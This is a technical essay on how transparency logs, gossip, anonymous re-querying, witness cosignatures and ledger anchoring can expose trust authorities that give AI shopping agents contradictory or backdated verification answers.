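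The promise proves only that the operator undertook to publish the entry, whereas an inclusion proof shows that a particular checkpoint already covers it. An agent that accepts a promise therefore acts before anyone else can see the entry, and the gap can be longer than the merge delay. Suppose the merge delay is 24 hours and the operator signs a promise at ten o'clock on Friday. It must add the entry by ten on Saturday, but it may show visitors a checkpoint that is up to 24 hours old. A checkpoint signed just before ten on Saturday, without the entry, can remain the latest one shown until just before ten on Sunday. The 2013 specification gave the longest time an entry could stay hidden as one merge delay, and Laurie and colleagues corrected this to two in version 2.0.

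A two-day delay is short compared with how long a certificate may be in use, but it is long for trust data. The signed answer about the laptop shop was valid for 14 hours. If the authority signed a false "verified" at 10 a.m. on Friday and attached a promise to log it within two days, the agent could buy the laptop a minute later and the answer would expire at midnight. The false entry might not become visible until 34 hours after that, so the log would help hold the authority to account but would not protect the buyer.

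Anyone who saved the operator's signed promise can check it by requesting an inclusion proof against any checkpoint dated after the merge delay has passed. If the operator broke the promise, the accuser can prove it with the signed promise, the later signed checkpoint, and a list of entries that matches the checkpoint's root but lacks the promised entry. The list must be complete because this kind of tree has no short proof that an entry is absent. If the operator refuses to answer, the accuser can get the list only from a monitor that has already copied it.

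Google's *Transparent Logging*, a guide for people who design new logs, compares promises to add an entry later with inclusion proofs, which show that the log already contains it. Promises let an operator accept entries while its storage is down and add them in large batches. But someone must check separately that the operator keeps its promises, and a promise it cannot keep may be worse than a refusal. A log that offers only inclusion proofs is simpler to audit, but submitters must wait for the next checkpoint.

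For trust data, this wait need not delay purchases. If the log records only changes of status, the laptop shop's "verified" entry may have been there for months, so the authority can attach an inclusion proof to every answer. Only a new change has to wait for a proof. An inclusion proof shows that the authority once published the status, but not that it is still the latest.

### What should the log contain?

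According to Trusted Shops' *Related Work*, the company's planned log will follow the model of Certificate Transparency. That model does not settle what the company should log as an entry. A certificate authority issues one certificate and the website shows it to every visitor, so the certificate is the obvious thing to log. A trust authority has no equally obvious entry because it signs a new answer for each request.

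Three choices are possible. Suppose an authority covers 50,000 shops, each of which changes status twice a year, and signs a million answers a day. If a full entry takes a kilobyte and a digest 32 bytes, the choices compare as follows:

| Logged item | Entries per year | Data per year | What a reader learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every answer | 365 million | 365 GB | every answer, with page and purpose |
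| A digest of every answer | 365 million | 12 GB | nothing, without the answer itself |
| Changes of status | 100,000 | 0.1 GB | the history of each shop's status |

After a year, an inclusion proof is 29 hashes for a log of all answers and 17 for a log of changes, so proof size hardly affects the choice between them. The logs differ more in what outsiders have to download and what they can learn from it.

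Logging every answer exposes the most. If agent A received "verified" and agent B received "revoked", both answers would appear in the same list, and the shop could find them without help from either agent. But the list would also show which product pages agents had visited and for what purpose. Even without names, this could reveal a lot about a shop's business and its customers.

A digest is a hash of the answer. Google recommends logging hashes where entries are very large or where the public should not have full access to them. An agent that holds an answer can hash it and ask for an inclusion proof, so the authority cannot pretend that it signed the answer at another time. However, the shop sees only hashes and cannot tell that one of them stands for "revoked", so a log of digests does little to expose silent revocation. A digest can also reveal a short, predictable statement, because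 anyone can hash "laptop shop: revoked" and look for a match. #trstd answers contain a random identifier, which prevents such guessing if it is long enough.

Logging status changes suits silent revocation best, because every withdrawal becomes a readable entry under the shop's name and the log holds nothing about agents. But the answers stay outside the log, so an authority could log "verified" and still send agent B a signed "revoked". Each answer would therefore have to refer to the log, for example by including the size of the checkpoint it was based on. That size could serve as the shared number that two conflicting #trstd answers lack. The first six entries of a log give the laptop shop only one latest status, so two signed answers that both give a checkpoint size of six but different statuses would prove misconduct, provided that both agents had the same log and the authority had committed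 to follow it.

IETF's *ANS v2* (2026), a draft naming system for AI agents, combines two of these choices. It logs every event in an agent's registration, but it logs only a hash of the description that the agent's developer supplies. A trust authority could similarly publish the shop's identifier and status in full and hash the remaining facts.

The log needs a rule for duplicates. Google's log software can reject an entry that matches an earlier one in the fields the designer selects. For certificates, the comparison ignores the time of logging so that each certificate appears only once. In a log of statuses, the same rule would leave out valid changes. If a laptop shop was verified on Wednesday, then revoked, then verified again on Monday, the log would reject Monday's entry as a duplicate of Wednesday's and still show the shop as revoked.

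An append-only log also preserves mistakes. If an authority wrongly revokes a shop for fraud, it can add a correction but cannot remove the accusation. Google describes a partial remedy in which the operator deletes an entry's text but keeps its hash. The root stays the same, so all proofs still work, and monitors can see that the text is missing.

### Backdating

After a fraud becomes public, an authority could sign a revocation and date it a month earlier to suggest that it had acted in time. A log limits this because every entry has a position as well as a date. In the example, the fifth entry is missing from Sunday's checkpoint and present in Monday's, so the operator must have added it between the two, even if the entry is dated in February. In general, an outsider who holds checkpoints of sizes *m* and *n*, with a consistency proof between them, can tell that the operator added entries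 *m* + 1 to *n* between the first checkpoint and the second.

The merge delay leaves some room for cheating. Certificate Transparency does not require entries to be in strict date order, because an honest operator may add an entry up to 24 hours after promising it. If the regulator's first checkpoint is from noon on Sunday, an entry missing from it but dated Saturday evening could still be legitimate. A missing entry dated Thursday was either backdated or added too late, and both break the rules.

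A backdated promise is riskier for the operator. Suppose the operator signs a promise on 10 March but dates it 1 March, with a merge delay of one day. The checkpoint it signed on 5 March should then already cover the entry. Anyone with the promise, that checkpoint and its list of entries can prove that the operator broke the promise.

The operator also writes the times in the checkpoints. Laurie and colleagues require each checkpoint to be later than the previous one and no earlier than the newest promise in the tree. These rules keep the dates in order, but an operator can still prepare a series of checkpoints in private and give them any dates that satisfy the rules. Outsiders should therefore record when they first received each checkpoint.

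The log does not verify the dates of events outside it, such as the day the authority last confirmed a shop's identity. Readers can tell when the authority published that date, but not whether anyone checked the shop's papers that day.

### Two histories, missing entries and unread logs

A dishonest operator can keep two logs under one name. It shows agent B a list in which the third entry revokes the laptop shop, and shows the shop a list in which the third entry concerns someone else. Neither party notices, because the operator signs checkpoints for both lists and supplies correct consistency proofs within each. This is called a split view, and only someone who sees both checkpoints can expose it, such as an independent witness or agents that compare what they received. In 2013 Laurie and colleagues described the logs as untrusted and expected their users to exchange checkpoints. Certificate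 Transparency Version 2.0 instead states that each log must be treated as a trusted third party, because the specification does not include mechanisms for comparing views.

An authority can also sign an answer and never submit it to the log. Under Certificate Transparency, Chrome and Safari accept a certificate only if the operators of at least two logs have promised to record it, so a certificate authority that wants to hide one needs more than one dishonest operator. Agents could likewise reject any "verified" answer that lacks evidence of logging. The same rule works badly for "revoked", because a cautious agent that rejects an unlogged revocation will still buy elsewhere. Unsigned errors never enter the log.

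Letting others submit statements to the log would help. Anyone may submit a certificate to a Certificate Transparency log if it leads back to an accepted certificate authority. A trust log could similarly accept any statement with the authority's valid signature, so agent B could publish the signed "revoked" statement it received. This would work best if someone other than the authority ran the log.

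Even when a log is complete, problems go undetected unless monitors download each new entry, recompute the root, compare it with the checkpoint and judge whether the entry is right. For certificates, the party best able to judge is usually also the one at risk, because a company knows which certificates it ordered and a false one lets an impostor pose as its website. A shop is in the same position when an authority wrongly revokes its status. If the authority wrongly calls a fraudulent shop "verified", however, the shop can see the false entry but profits from it, and the buyers who stand to lose their money have probably never heard of the log.

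## Can agents catch contradictions by comparing answers?

If an authority tells agent A that a shop is verified and agent B that it is revoked, comparing the two answers exposes the lie. Agents could compare answers by passing on what they received, or by asking again in a way that hides who is asking. Agents that do neither cannot discover the contradiction, whatever cryptography protects each answer.

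### Why isolated agents notice nothing

Mazières and Shasha (2002), in *Building secure file systems out of Byzantine storage*, studied how to keep files on a server that its users don't trust. Ideally, the users would notice any misbehaviour at once, but Mazières and Shasha concluded that no design can achieve this. The reason carries over to trust data:

1. Suppose an honest authority tells everyone that the laptop shop is verified. Agent A receives a valid "verified" and accepts it, as it should.
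2. Suppose instead that an honest authority tells everyone that the shop is revoked. Agent B receives a valid "revoked" and accepts it.
3. Now a dishonest authority sends A exactly what A received in step 1, and sends B exactly what B received in step 2.
4. A's software can only judge what A has received, which is the same as in step 1, so A accepts the answer again. B does the same with its own.
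5. Neither agent can therefore detect the lie until it learns something about what the other received, by a route that the authority doesn't control.

A log does not remove this limit, because a dishonest operator can keep one log for A and another for B.

Mazières and Shasha proposed a weaker guarantee, fork consistency. If the server hides even one of a user's changes from another user, those two users never see each other's changes again. Li, Krohn and colleagues (2004) built a file system with this property, the *Secure Untrusted Data Repository (SUNDR)*. In its simplest version, each user who reads or changes a file signs the complete history of operations up to that point. As in Chun and colleagues' shared-server example, hiding A's change from B creates two histories. B's software then rejects anything A signs later, because A's history lacks B's last operation. The server has to keep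 the two histories apart forever, because a single message passing from one to the other would expose it.

Programmers who share files would soon notice if a colleague's work stopped appearing. But agents that fetch trust data write nothing that other agents expect to see, so an authority could show them different data for years without a missing update to alert them.

Li and colleagues suggested two ways to shorten the deception. Users can leave their network addresses in a shared file so they can find one another and compare their latest operations directly. Or a trusted machine can update one file every five seconds. Users who see its latest update know that if the server has separated them, it did so within the last five seconds.

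### Passing answers and checkpoints around

Engineers call this kind of exchange gossip. Agents could exchange signed answers or checkpoints, and checkpoints work much better. Suppose an authority covers 50,000 equally popular shops and each agent holds answers about 20 of them. Two agents have on average 20 × 20 / 50,000 = 0.008 shops in common, so fewer than one pair in a hundred has anything to compare. A checkpoint covers every shop in the log, so any two agents can compare theirs.

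If two checkpoints from the same log give the same size but different root hashes, they prove a split view. If the sizes differ, the agents need a consistency proof, which the operator of a forked log cannot produce. But the operator can say that its server is down, so a missing proof doesn't establish a fork. Someone with a copy of the larger log can check for one by computing the root hash of its first entries, up to the smaller checkpoint's size, and comparing the result with that checkpoint's root hash. #trstd has no log yet, so its agents could exchange only answers.

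The original design of Certificate Transparency called on all clients to gossip but left the method to a later document (Educated Guesswork, *A hard look at Certificate Transparency*, 2023). Nordberg, Gillmor and Ritter (2018) tried to define one in *Gossiping in CT*, a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet protocols. They proposed three channels because browsers and websites would each adopt only some of them.

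Through one channel, a browser would save the certificates and log promises it receives from a website and return them to that website on a later visit. The website would pass them to auditors, who check whether the logs included the certificates as promised. If an impostor intercepted the earlier visit, the browser would eventually reach the real website and hand over the impostor's certificate. The website's operator learns little from this, since they already know that the browser visited.

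Agents could use the same method for trust data by leaving each signed answer with the shop it describes. A shop that received "verified" when it checked its own status would then also have the "revoked" that B left, giving it two contradictory signed answers. This would help against false revocations, but a fraudulent shop that the authority falsely calls "verified" would delete the evidence.

Browsers and auditors would also exchange checkpoints through websites, leaving those they had seen and picking up those others had left. A checkpoint doesn't name any website, but a log could give one browser a unique checkpoint and recognise that browser wherever the checkpoint turned up. Nordberg and colleagues therefore told browsers to ignore logs that sign more than one checkpoint an hour, and to ignore checkpoints older than 14 days. That leaves at most 24 × 14 = 336 different checkpoints per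 log.

The remaining channel runs directly from the browser to an auditor that the user trusts. It needs no help from websites, but it reveals the user's browsing history to the auditor, so Nordberg and colleagues expected few people to choose it.

### Why browsers never gossiped

In March 2017 Melinda Shore, co-chair of the working group responsible for *Gossiping in CT*, asked the IETF to publish the draft as an experimental standard. According to the IETF's history of the draft, she reported that nobody disagreed with its technical content and that several implementations were under way. But few members had shown interest, and she knew of no vendor that planned to deploy it.

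A reviewer then found a privacy problem, described in the IETF's *AD Review*. If a browser collects a log's promise in one place and returns it from another without the user visiting the site, the website can link the two locations. The next version forbade browsers to return promises in the background. At a meeting in July 2018, one participant warned that gossip might be impossible to deploy if people feared tracking. The group decided not to stay open for gossip, according to Shore's *Minutes IETF102* (2018). The IETF marked the draft as dead in February 2020. Kong and colleagues reported in 2026 that nobody had standardised or deployed any of the gossip protocols proposed for Certificate Transparency.

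Gossip also had practical problems besides privacy. Browsers have no ordinary way to find and contact one another, as Educated Guesswork points out, so two of the draft's three channels ran through websites, which would have needed extra software and storage. Nordberg and colleagues also acknowledged that a browser gets no direct benefit from passing on checkpoints if it doesn't fetch proofs. Gossip thus relied on many independent parties to do work that mainly protected others. Monitors can exchange checkpoints fairly easily because they are servers that already follow the logs.

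### Asking again by another route

An agent can also look for a second answer itself, either over a network path that hides its identity from the authority or from a copy that someone else fetched for many agents. A second path does not help if the authority recognises the agent on both, because it can give the same answer each time.

The IETF explored both options for Privacy Pass, a system of anonymous tokens that can, for example, spare a person from solving a CAPTCHA. The token issuer must give every user the same public key, because it could later recognise the tokens of a user who had a unique key. *Key Consistency and Discovery* (Davidson, Finkel and colleagues, 2023) defines two key sets with the same identifier as consistent if they are equal, and a key set as globally consistent if it equals every other set with that identifier. #trstd's key set must also be globally consistent.

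Davidson and colleagues note that fetching the key directly gives no protection if the server and the key's source collude. They suggest having many users fetch it through a shared cache, querying several independent caches, or confirming the cached copy through an anonymising network.

Beurdouche, Finkel and colleagues (2024) turned the shared cache into a protocol in *Checking Resource Consistency with HTTP Mirrors*. A mirror is a server that fetches a file and gives the same stored copy to everyone who asks. The client compares its own copy with the mirror's, and must not use its own if they differ. If the mirrors are honest, a match shows that the client has the same copy as the mirrors' other users. If at least one is dishonest, Beurdouche and colleagues put the probability of discovering an inconsistency at

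1 − 1/2^(*k*−1)

for *k* separate checks, which is 50% for two checks and 94% for five. They do not derive the formula, and it cannot hold if the authority controls every mirror, because all the copies would then match.

Mirrors would suit #trstd's key set, which is one public file, better than its answers. Each answer has its own random identifier and timestamp, so two answers never match exactly even when the authority is honest, and the agent would have to compare only the status and the facts. An answer also covers one page and one purpose, so buyers looking at different laptops in the same shop would not share a copy. If the authority revokes a shop while the mirror still holds "verified", an agent that discards its own newer answer would lose a genuine warning. It would be safer to keep both answers and postpone the purchase.

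*Key Consistency by Double-Checking via a Semi-Trusted Proxy* (Schwartz, 2022) describes a method in which a client fetches a file twice and accepts it only if both copies are identical. The first copy comes from a proxy that stores one copy for all its users. The second comes from the original server over an encrypted connection that the proxy cannot read, preferably through the same proxy so that the server doesn't see the client's network address. A file forged by the proxy would not match the server's copy, and a file the server tailored to one client would not match the proxy's shared copy. The method fails if the proxy and the server collude.

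The procedure also works for "file not found" errors. If both requests return this error, the client knows that the proxy's other users receive it too. This would help a #trstd agent decide whether to believe an unsigned "not found", although the agent still could not prove to anyone else what the authority had sent.

None of these proposals became a standard. The draft by Davidson and colleagues expired in January 2024 and the one on mirrors in August 2024.

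### What anonymous probes can find

If an authority cannot tell requests apart, it cannot choose whom to deceive. Suppose it gives a false answer to a share *q* of all requests about a shop, and an inspector sends *n* anonymous probes while the shop's true status stays the same. All the probes receive the true answer with probability (1 − *q*)^*n*, and all receive the false one with probability *q*^*n*. The inspector therefore sees both answers with probability

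1 − (1 − *q*)^*n* − *q*^*n*.

If 1% of requests get a false answer, 100 probes have about a 63% chance of returning both the true and the false answer. This is 1 − 0.99^100, ignoring the negligible chance that all 100 answers are false.

| Share of false answers | 10 probes | 100 probes | 1,000 probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

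If 1% of answers are false, the inspector needs 299 probes for a 95% chance of receiving at least one false answer. Doing this for all 50,000 shops takes about 15 million requests, which is 15 times the normal daily load of an authority that signs a million answers a day. Inspectors would have to concentrate on shops where they suspect false answers, and the authority may limit how often they can ask.

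An agent that has received a false answer can detect the lie much more easily than an inspector can. If 1% of answers are false, a second, anonymous request will return the true answer with 99% probability. Inspectors would almost never catch an authority that lies to only one buyer, but that buyer's agent could catch it by asking once more, anonymously, before paying.

These figures hold only if the authority can't tell who is asking. If it recognises its target and lies only to that agent, the inspector's probes all get the true answer, so it can't detect the contradiction however many it sends. If the authority recognises 90 out of 100 probes and answers those truthfully, only the other ten can expose a false answer. At a 1% rate of false answers, the chance of detection then falls from 63% to 9.6%.

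A server can still recognize an agent that hides its network address. Schwartz warns that a server may link requests by how the client opens its encrypted connections or by how long messages take to travel. The page URL that #trstd agents send may also contain a tracking token. Two requests about a little-known shop that arrive ten seconds apart probably come from the same buyer, and the authority can send the same false answer to both without knowing who the buyer is.

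This risk falls when many agents ask at once. Suppose *N* agents ask about the same shop at the same time in each of *M* rounds, and the authority tries to deceive the same agent every round with a single false answer. If it cannot tell the requests apart, it succeeds with probability 1/*N*^*M*. That is one in a million for 100 agents and three rounds, but most small shops will never have 100 agents asking at once.

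Davidson and colleagues doubted that any anonymising network could handle widespread use of such checks. The charter of an IETF group working on public directories of encryption keys nevertheless includes the idea. According to the IETF's *Key Transparency (keytrans) Internet Drafts*, small groups of users may use a channel outside the service to compare what they see, while larger groups may use an anonymous check with the provider.

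### Could a few large operators do the comparing?

A company that runs thousands of shopping agents on its own servers already has every answer they receive, so it can search its own database for contradictions. Its agents don't need to find one another, and websites don't need to install anything. Nordberg and colleagues saw a similar opportunity for web crawlers, which have no individual user and no expectation of privacy. A shopping agent does have a user, but its operator can already see the purchase, so comparing answers internally reveals nothing new about the user.

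The operator could also fetch one answer and share it among all its agents until it expires. The authority would then see only the operator and could not single out a customer. This works with #trstd answers because they do not name the agent that asked.

Chrome offers a partial precedent. According to Educated Guesswork, it checks whether Google has a record of the log promises from a small proportion of connections. With the default settings, the query conceals which promise the browser is checking, and the browser uploads the details only if Google should have a record of the promise but doesn't. Browsers don't need to communicate with one another, but users have to rely on Google, and an attacker who controls a user's network can block the report. Users of AI agents would similarly depend on the operator to look for contradictions and disclose them.

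An authority could still recognise the operator and give all its agents the same false answer. An internal search would never reveal this, so operators would have to compare answers with one another. Five operators form only ten pairs, so this is far easier to arrange than gossip among browsers. If the authority kept a log, operators could exchange checkpoints without telling competitors where their customers shop. The checkpoints would also cover rarely visited shops, so those would no longer be a problem.

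Even then, the operators would need recent checkpoints. Design notes from Sigsum (2021), a transparency log project, describe an attacker who controls where a monitor gets its checkpoints and gives it genuine but old ones. The monitor falls further behind while others accept newer entries that it has not seen. No two checkpoints conflict, so nobody can prove misconduct afterwards. One participant in the discussion wanted monitors to collect checkpoints from many sources. Another said this would be a large burden and easy to misconfigure, doubted that it would happen in practice, and preferred to have independent parties check the time on each checkpoint before signing it.

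## How do witnesses stop a log from keeping two histories?

A witness is an independent party that signs a log's checkpoint only if it is consistent with the checkpoints the witness has already seen. An agent that accepts only checkpoints with enough of these signatures doesn't have to find other agents and compare answers with them, because the witnesses have already checked for consistency. The agent never contacts the witnesses, so they learn nothing about its user. This avoids the discovery and privacy problems that helped keep gossip out of browsers.

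The rules come from C2SP, a project where cryptography engineers publish shared specifications. Its *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* describes how a log's operator obtains witnesses' signatures, called cosignatures, and *Transparency Log Cosignatures* defines their format and meaning.

### What a witness checks

Take the log that grew from four entries to six. A witness cosigned Sunday's checkpoint, with the root *R₄*, and on Monday the operator wants a cosignature for *R₆*:

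1. The operator sends the witness the old size (four), a consistency proof from four entries to six (the single hash *N₅₆*) and the new signed checkpoint.
2. The witness looks up the log's name in its list and checks the signature with the public key it holds for that log. It refuses logs that it doesn't know.
3. It compares the old size with the size of the last checkpoint it cosigned for this log. If they differ, it replies with the size on its record, so that the operator can prepare the right proof.
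4. It checks the proof against its own copy of *R₄*. If the old and new sizes are equal, the two root hashes must be identical.
5. It stores the new checkpoint in place of the old one.
6. It returns a cosignature that covers the checkpoint and the current time.

The operator attaches the cosignatures to the checkpoint and gives both to agents with each inclusion proof. An agent that knows the public keys of the log and the witnesses can check the signatures and the proof offline.

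In this log, the fifth entry restores the laptop shop's status after Friday's revocation. A dishonest operator could prepare a second history for agent B that omits this entry, so the shop still appears revoked. But the witness has already cosigned *R₆* from the first history. If the operator now submits six entries from the second, the sizes match but the roots differ, so the witness refuses to cosign. It also refuses if the operator submits seven entries from the second history, because the operator can't produce a consistency proof between two lists that diverge at the fifth entry.

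The witness must store the new checkpoint before it replies, and it must not process another request between checking the checkpoint and storing it. Otherwise an operator could send checkpoints for five and six entries at once. The witness might check both against the old record, save the one for six and then overwrite it with the one for five. It would then have cosigned six entries but have a record of only five, so the operator could get it to cosign a different sixth entry.

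The protocol allows witnesses to keep a record of requests they refuse, because these can be useful evidence. But a witness authenticates a request only by the log's signature on the checkpoint, so anyone can send it a genuine checkpoint with a wrong proof. A failed proof alone therefore does not incriminate the log's operator, but two signed checkpoints with the same size and different roots do.

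A witness has nothing to compare with the first checkpoint it receives from a log. *Witness* (2025), the documentation for a widely used program, says the witness may accept this checkpoint on trust. A witness that loses its records and starts again could therefore cosign a second history without detecting the conflict, which makes it no better for security than a dishonest witness.

### How many cosignatures are enough?

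One witness cannot rule out a split view, because it may be working with the operator. Agents therefore require cosignatures from at least *k* of *n* witnesses, a minimum known as a quorum. Suppose that *f* of the witnesses are dishonest and that the operator keeps two conflicting histories:

1. Each of the *n − f* honest witnesses signs at most one of the histories.
2. Each of the *f* dishonest witnesses may sign both.
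3. The two histories together can therefore collect at most *(n − f) + 2f = n + f* cosignatures.
4. They need *k* each, or *2k* in all.

Both histories can pass only if *2k ≤ n + f*. To prevent this, the quorum must satisfy

*k > (n + f)/2*.

With ten witnesses, three of them dishonest, *k* must exceed 6.5, so agents need seven cosignatures. If they required only six, both histories could get enough cosignatures: the three dishonest witnesses could sign both, while three honest witnesses signed the first and three other honest witnesses signed the second.

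The quorum also can't be too high, because dishonest witnesses may refuse to sign. For the log to keep working without them, *k* can be at most *n − f*. Both conditions can hold only if *n > 3f*, so tolerating three dishonest witnesses requires at least ten witnesses in total. CTng can use a lower threshold because its monitors also exchange what they receive.

| Quorum | Dishonest witnesses it withstands | Missing cosignatures it allows |
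|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 of 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 of 5 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 of 10 | 1 | 4 |
| 7 of 10 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 of 10 | 5 | 2 |

Requiring a bare majority of an odd number of witnesses does not protect against even one dishonest witness. Such quorums are still common in examples and test systems. Rudberg (2026), in *Named policies for Sigsum*, uses three of five to illustrate a simple rule, and one of Sigsum's test policies requires two of three for reliability.

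Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* describes a working service that lets people look up one another's public keys for the encryption program age and records every key in a log. The log has three witnesses, which belong to Google's TrustFabric team, the VPN company Mullvad and Valsorda's own company, Geomys, and any two of them form a quorum. Valsorda writes that users are safe from a split view unless a quorum of witnesses colludes with the log. By the condition above, however, one colluding witness is enough, because it can sign one history with the second witness and the other history with the third.

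Geomys runs both the log and one of its three witnesses. If it turned dishonest, it could show one history to Google and another to Mullvad, and each history would get the required two cosignatures. Requiring all three would prevent this, but an outage at any witness would then hold up new entries. Valsorda built the service as a demonstration and registered its log for testing, so the weakness does little harm there. If a trust authority copied the arrangement, the witnesses would not protect users from the authority, which is the main reason to have them.

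The count *f* must therefore include every witness that the operator owns or can pressure. Sigsum's first production policy relies on three witnesses, run by Glasklar Teknik, Mullvad and Tillitis. Rudberg acknowledges as a weakness that these three separate companies have the same parent. If the parent ordered them to cooperate with a dishonest log, *n* and *f* would both be three, and no quorum would help. A court order could have the same effect on witnesses that all operate in one country.

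### What does a cosignature mean?

C2SP defines a cosignature as a witness's statement that, at a given time, the largest consistent checkpoint it had observed from the log had a given root hash. In the older of the two signature formats, the witness signs a fixed header line, the time in seconds and the text of the checkpoint, so nobody can later attach the cosignature to another checkpoint or change its date.

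In a 2022 debate among Sigsum developers, Rasmus Dahlberg pointed out that a single cosignature doesn't rule out a split view. It means only that nobody has presented one to that witness, so confidence that everyone sees the same log requires several independent witnesses.

Niels Möller later broke a timestamped cosignature down into three claims:

- The witness has observed this tree, published by this log.
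- At the stated time, it was the latest one the witness had seen from the log.
- The tree includes every entry that the witness has ever cosigned for this log.

The last claim adds nothing if this is the witness's first cosignature for the log, and an agent that sees only one cosignature can't tell whether it is. Möller noted that two cosignatures from the same witness are more informative, because together they show that all the entries in the smaller tree are still present in the larger one.

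Möller didn't consider this a serious gap for someone deciding whether to accept an entry, because the log's past matters less to them than its future. Once an honest witness has cosigned a checkpoint that covers the entry, it will refuse any later checkpoint that leaves the entry out. To Möller, a cosignature is meant to show that the operator has published the entry in a way that is hard to undo, but someone still has to find the entry and object to it.

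Witnesses don't evaluate the content of a log's entries. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* gives the example of a firmware log, whose witness could not tell whether the firmware is legitimate. Likewise, in a log of trust data, a false "verified" would collect as many cosignatures as a true one. Because witnesses don't evaluate content, they need little storage or computation, and one witness can serve many unrelated logs. For each log, it has to store only the latest checkpoint, and the consistency proof it checks never exceeds 63 hashes.

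A witness may promise more than this, such as keeping a full copy of the log. The cosignature does not contain such promises, so whoever chooses the witnesses has to learn of them separately.

C2SP recommends that new systems use ML-DSA-44, a signature scheme designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. Each signature takes 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for Ed25519, so seven cosignatures with their timestamps take about 17 kilobytes instead of half a kilobyte.

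### Agents and monitors must share witnesses

Two agents that read the same history are still at risk if the monitor reads a different one. Whether cosignatures prevent this depends on which witnesses the agents and the monitor rely on.

Möller described the extreme case, in which a client and a monitor trust entirely different sets of witnesses. The operator can then show one tree to the first set and another to the second without anyone noticing, even if every witness is honest, because each sees only one consistent history. This could easily happen with trust data, although Möller called the case "somewhat pathologic". An AI company would choose the witnesses for its shopping agents, and a shop, regulator or consumer group would choose those for its own monitor, perhaps without knowing which ones the AI company had chosen.

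A partial overlap may not be enough either. Suppose the agents and the monitor each trust five witnesses, three of them shared. If each side requires three cosignatures, the operator can get two from the witnesses that only that side trusts and one from a shared witness. By using a different shared witness for each side, the operator avoids needing any witness to sign both histories. If each side requires four, at least two must come from the three shared witnesses, so at least one witness would have to sign both histories, and the split fails if that witness is honest.

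Where both sides use the same *n* witnesses, they may still set different thresholds. If agents require *kₐ* cosignatures and monitors *kₘ*, the earlier argument gives the condition

*kₐ + kₘ > n + f*.

Agents can therefore accept fewer cosignatures if monitors require more. This is useful because an agent's purchase may depend on a recent checkpoint, while a monitor can wait for slow witnesses. In Valsorda's example, clients require cosignatures from three of ten operators, so the log must periodically give monitors cosignatures from at least eight. Any group of three and any group of eight then share at least one operator, which is enough if every operator is honest. With one dishonest operator, monitors would need nine, so that the groups share at least two.

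If agents require three cosignatures and monitors require eight, an operator could still give two agents conflicting histories, each with three cosignatures. But if all the witnesses are honest, neither history can then collect more than seven, so monitors receive no acceptable checkpoint. Monitors should treat a long gap between checkpoints as a warning, although an outage could also cause one.

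An operator that can't split the log may instead try to delay the monitors by giving them an old but genuine checkpoint. Monitors can guard against this by checking that the cosignatures' timestamps are recent. Suppose an agent accepts a checkpoint cosigned at ten o'clock, and a monitor accepts only checkpoints cosigned after eleven. If the thresholds satisfy the condition, at least one honest witness has signed both checkpoints, and the later one must contain everything in the earlier one. The monitor will therefore find the entry the agent relied on. Valsorda's first version of the keyserver lacked this check, and adding it took 15 lines of code.

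This works only if a log with no new entries also obtains fresh cosignatures. Its operator can resubmit the same checkpoint, and the witnesses will return new timestamps. Valsorda's service does this once a day, so a monitor that sees cosignatures several days old has reason to be suspicious.

The C2SP protocol has no finished method for getting the extra cosignatures to monitors, and a note at the end of the specification lists this as an open task. Some operators could collect a larger set in the background, while others might need the witnesses to deal with monitors directly.

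Möller also suggested making splits harder by hiding the witness's identity. If a witness asked for the checkpoint anonymously, the operator would have to commit to one history before learning who was asking, and could not reliably sort the witnesses into two groups. In the C2SP protocol, the operator contacts the witness and so always knows which one it is addressing, which leaves only the quorum to protect against splits.

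### Anchoring checkpoints in a public ledger

An operator can publish its checkpoints in a ledger that many independent computers already maintain, such as a blockchain, instead of recruiting witnesses. Everyone who sees the same ledger then sees the same checkpoints.

Catena, a 2017 design by Alin Tomescu and Srinivas Devadas, uses Bitcoin to stop a log from keeping two histories. The log's operator puts each statement, such as a checkpoint, into a Bitcoin transaction. Each transaction spends a small amount of money from the previous one, which links them in a chain. Bitcoin's rules prevent anyone from spending the same money twice, so only one transaction can follow each link. To fork the log, the operator would have to fork Bitcoin, which takes a large share of the network's computing power.

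A Catena client downloads the header of every block and a short proof that a block contains the operator's transaction, instead of the whole blockchain. A header takes 80 bytes and a new block appears about every ten minutes, so a year of headers comes to roughly four megabytes. For trust data, the delay is harder to accept than the download. Bitcoin users commonly wait for six blocks, about an hour, before they treat a transaction as final, so a revocation would take that long to reach agents that accept only anchored checkpoints.

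In HCS-27, a draft specification, the operator publishes the log's root hash to a topic, or message channel, on another kind of ledger, which runs the open-source software Hiero. The ledger gives each message a timestamp that outsiders can verify. *Agent Name Service*, a design document for a registry of AI agents, adopts this method because one organisation may both register agents and run the log of registrations. That organisation would hold the key that signs checkpoints, so someone who took control of it could forge events without any independent check. According to the document, an observer who checks the topic will detect any rewriting of the log.

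That conclusion holds only if the ledger itself resists forks. For Bitcoin, this means that no attacker controls too much computing power. For ledgers whose members vote on the order of messages, it typically means that honest members hold more than two thirds of the voting power. Everyone must also know which topic belongs to the log, since a dishonest operator could open a second topic and direct some agents to it.

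Agents also need a reliable way to read the ledger. If an agent asks a single server for the latest message, that server can withhold it, so the agent must trust the server instead of the log. Catena clients can check block headers themselves, but they must still reach at least one honest source of headers.

The ledger differs from a witness mainly in that it does not check consistency. A witness refuses to sign a checkpoint that drops an earlier entry, but the ledger records it like any other message. To discover the problem, someone must request a consistency proof between the two published roots. An operator can also give agent B a checkpoint that the operator never anchored. Anchoring protects B only if B looks for the checkpoint on the ledger before relying on it.

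Anchoring is therefore a good way to establish when a checkpoint existed and to preserve evidence that the operator can't delete. Cosignatures are more practical for agents that must decide within seconds, because they arrive with the answer and need no further connection. An operator could also combine the two by having witnesses cosign every checkpoint and anchoring one checkpoint a day, so that even witnesses who later conspired with the operator could not replace the log's older history.

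### Who runs witnesses in 2026?

Witness software is ready for use, but most public witnesses are still test systems. The first sizeable network grew out of OmniWitness, a program from Google's TrustFabric team. Volunteers used it to follow several existing logs, including those for packages in the Go programming language, Android system software and Linux firmware updates. According to Transparency.dev, they found it difficult to keep every witness's software and list of logs up to date.

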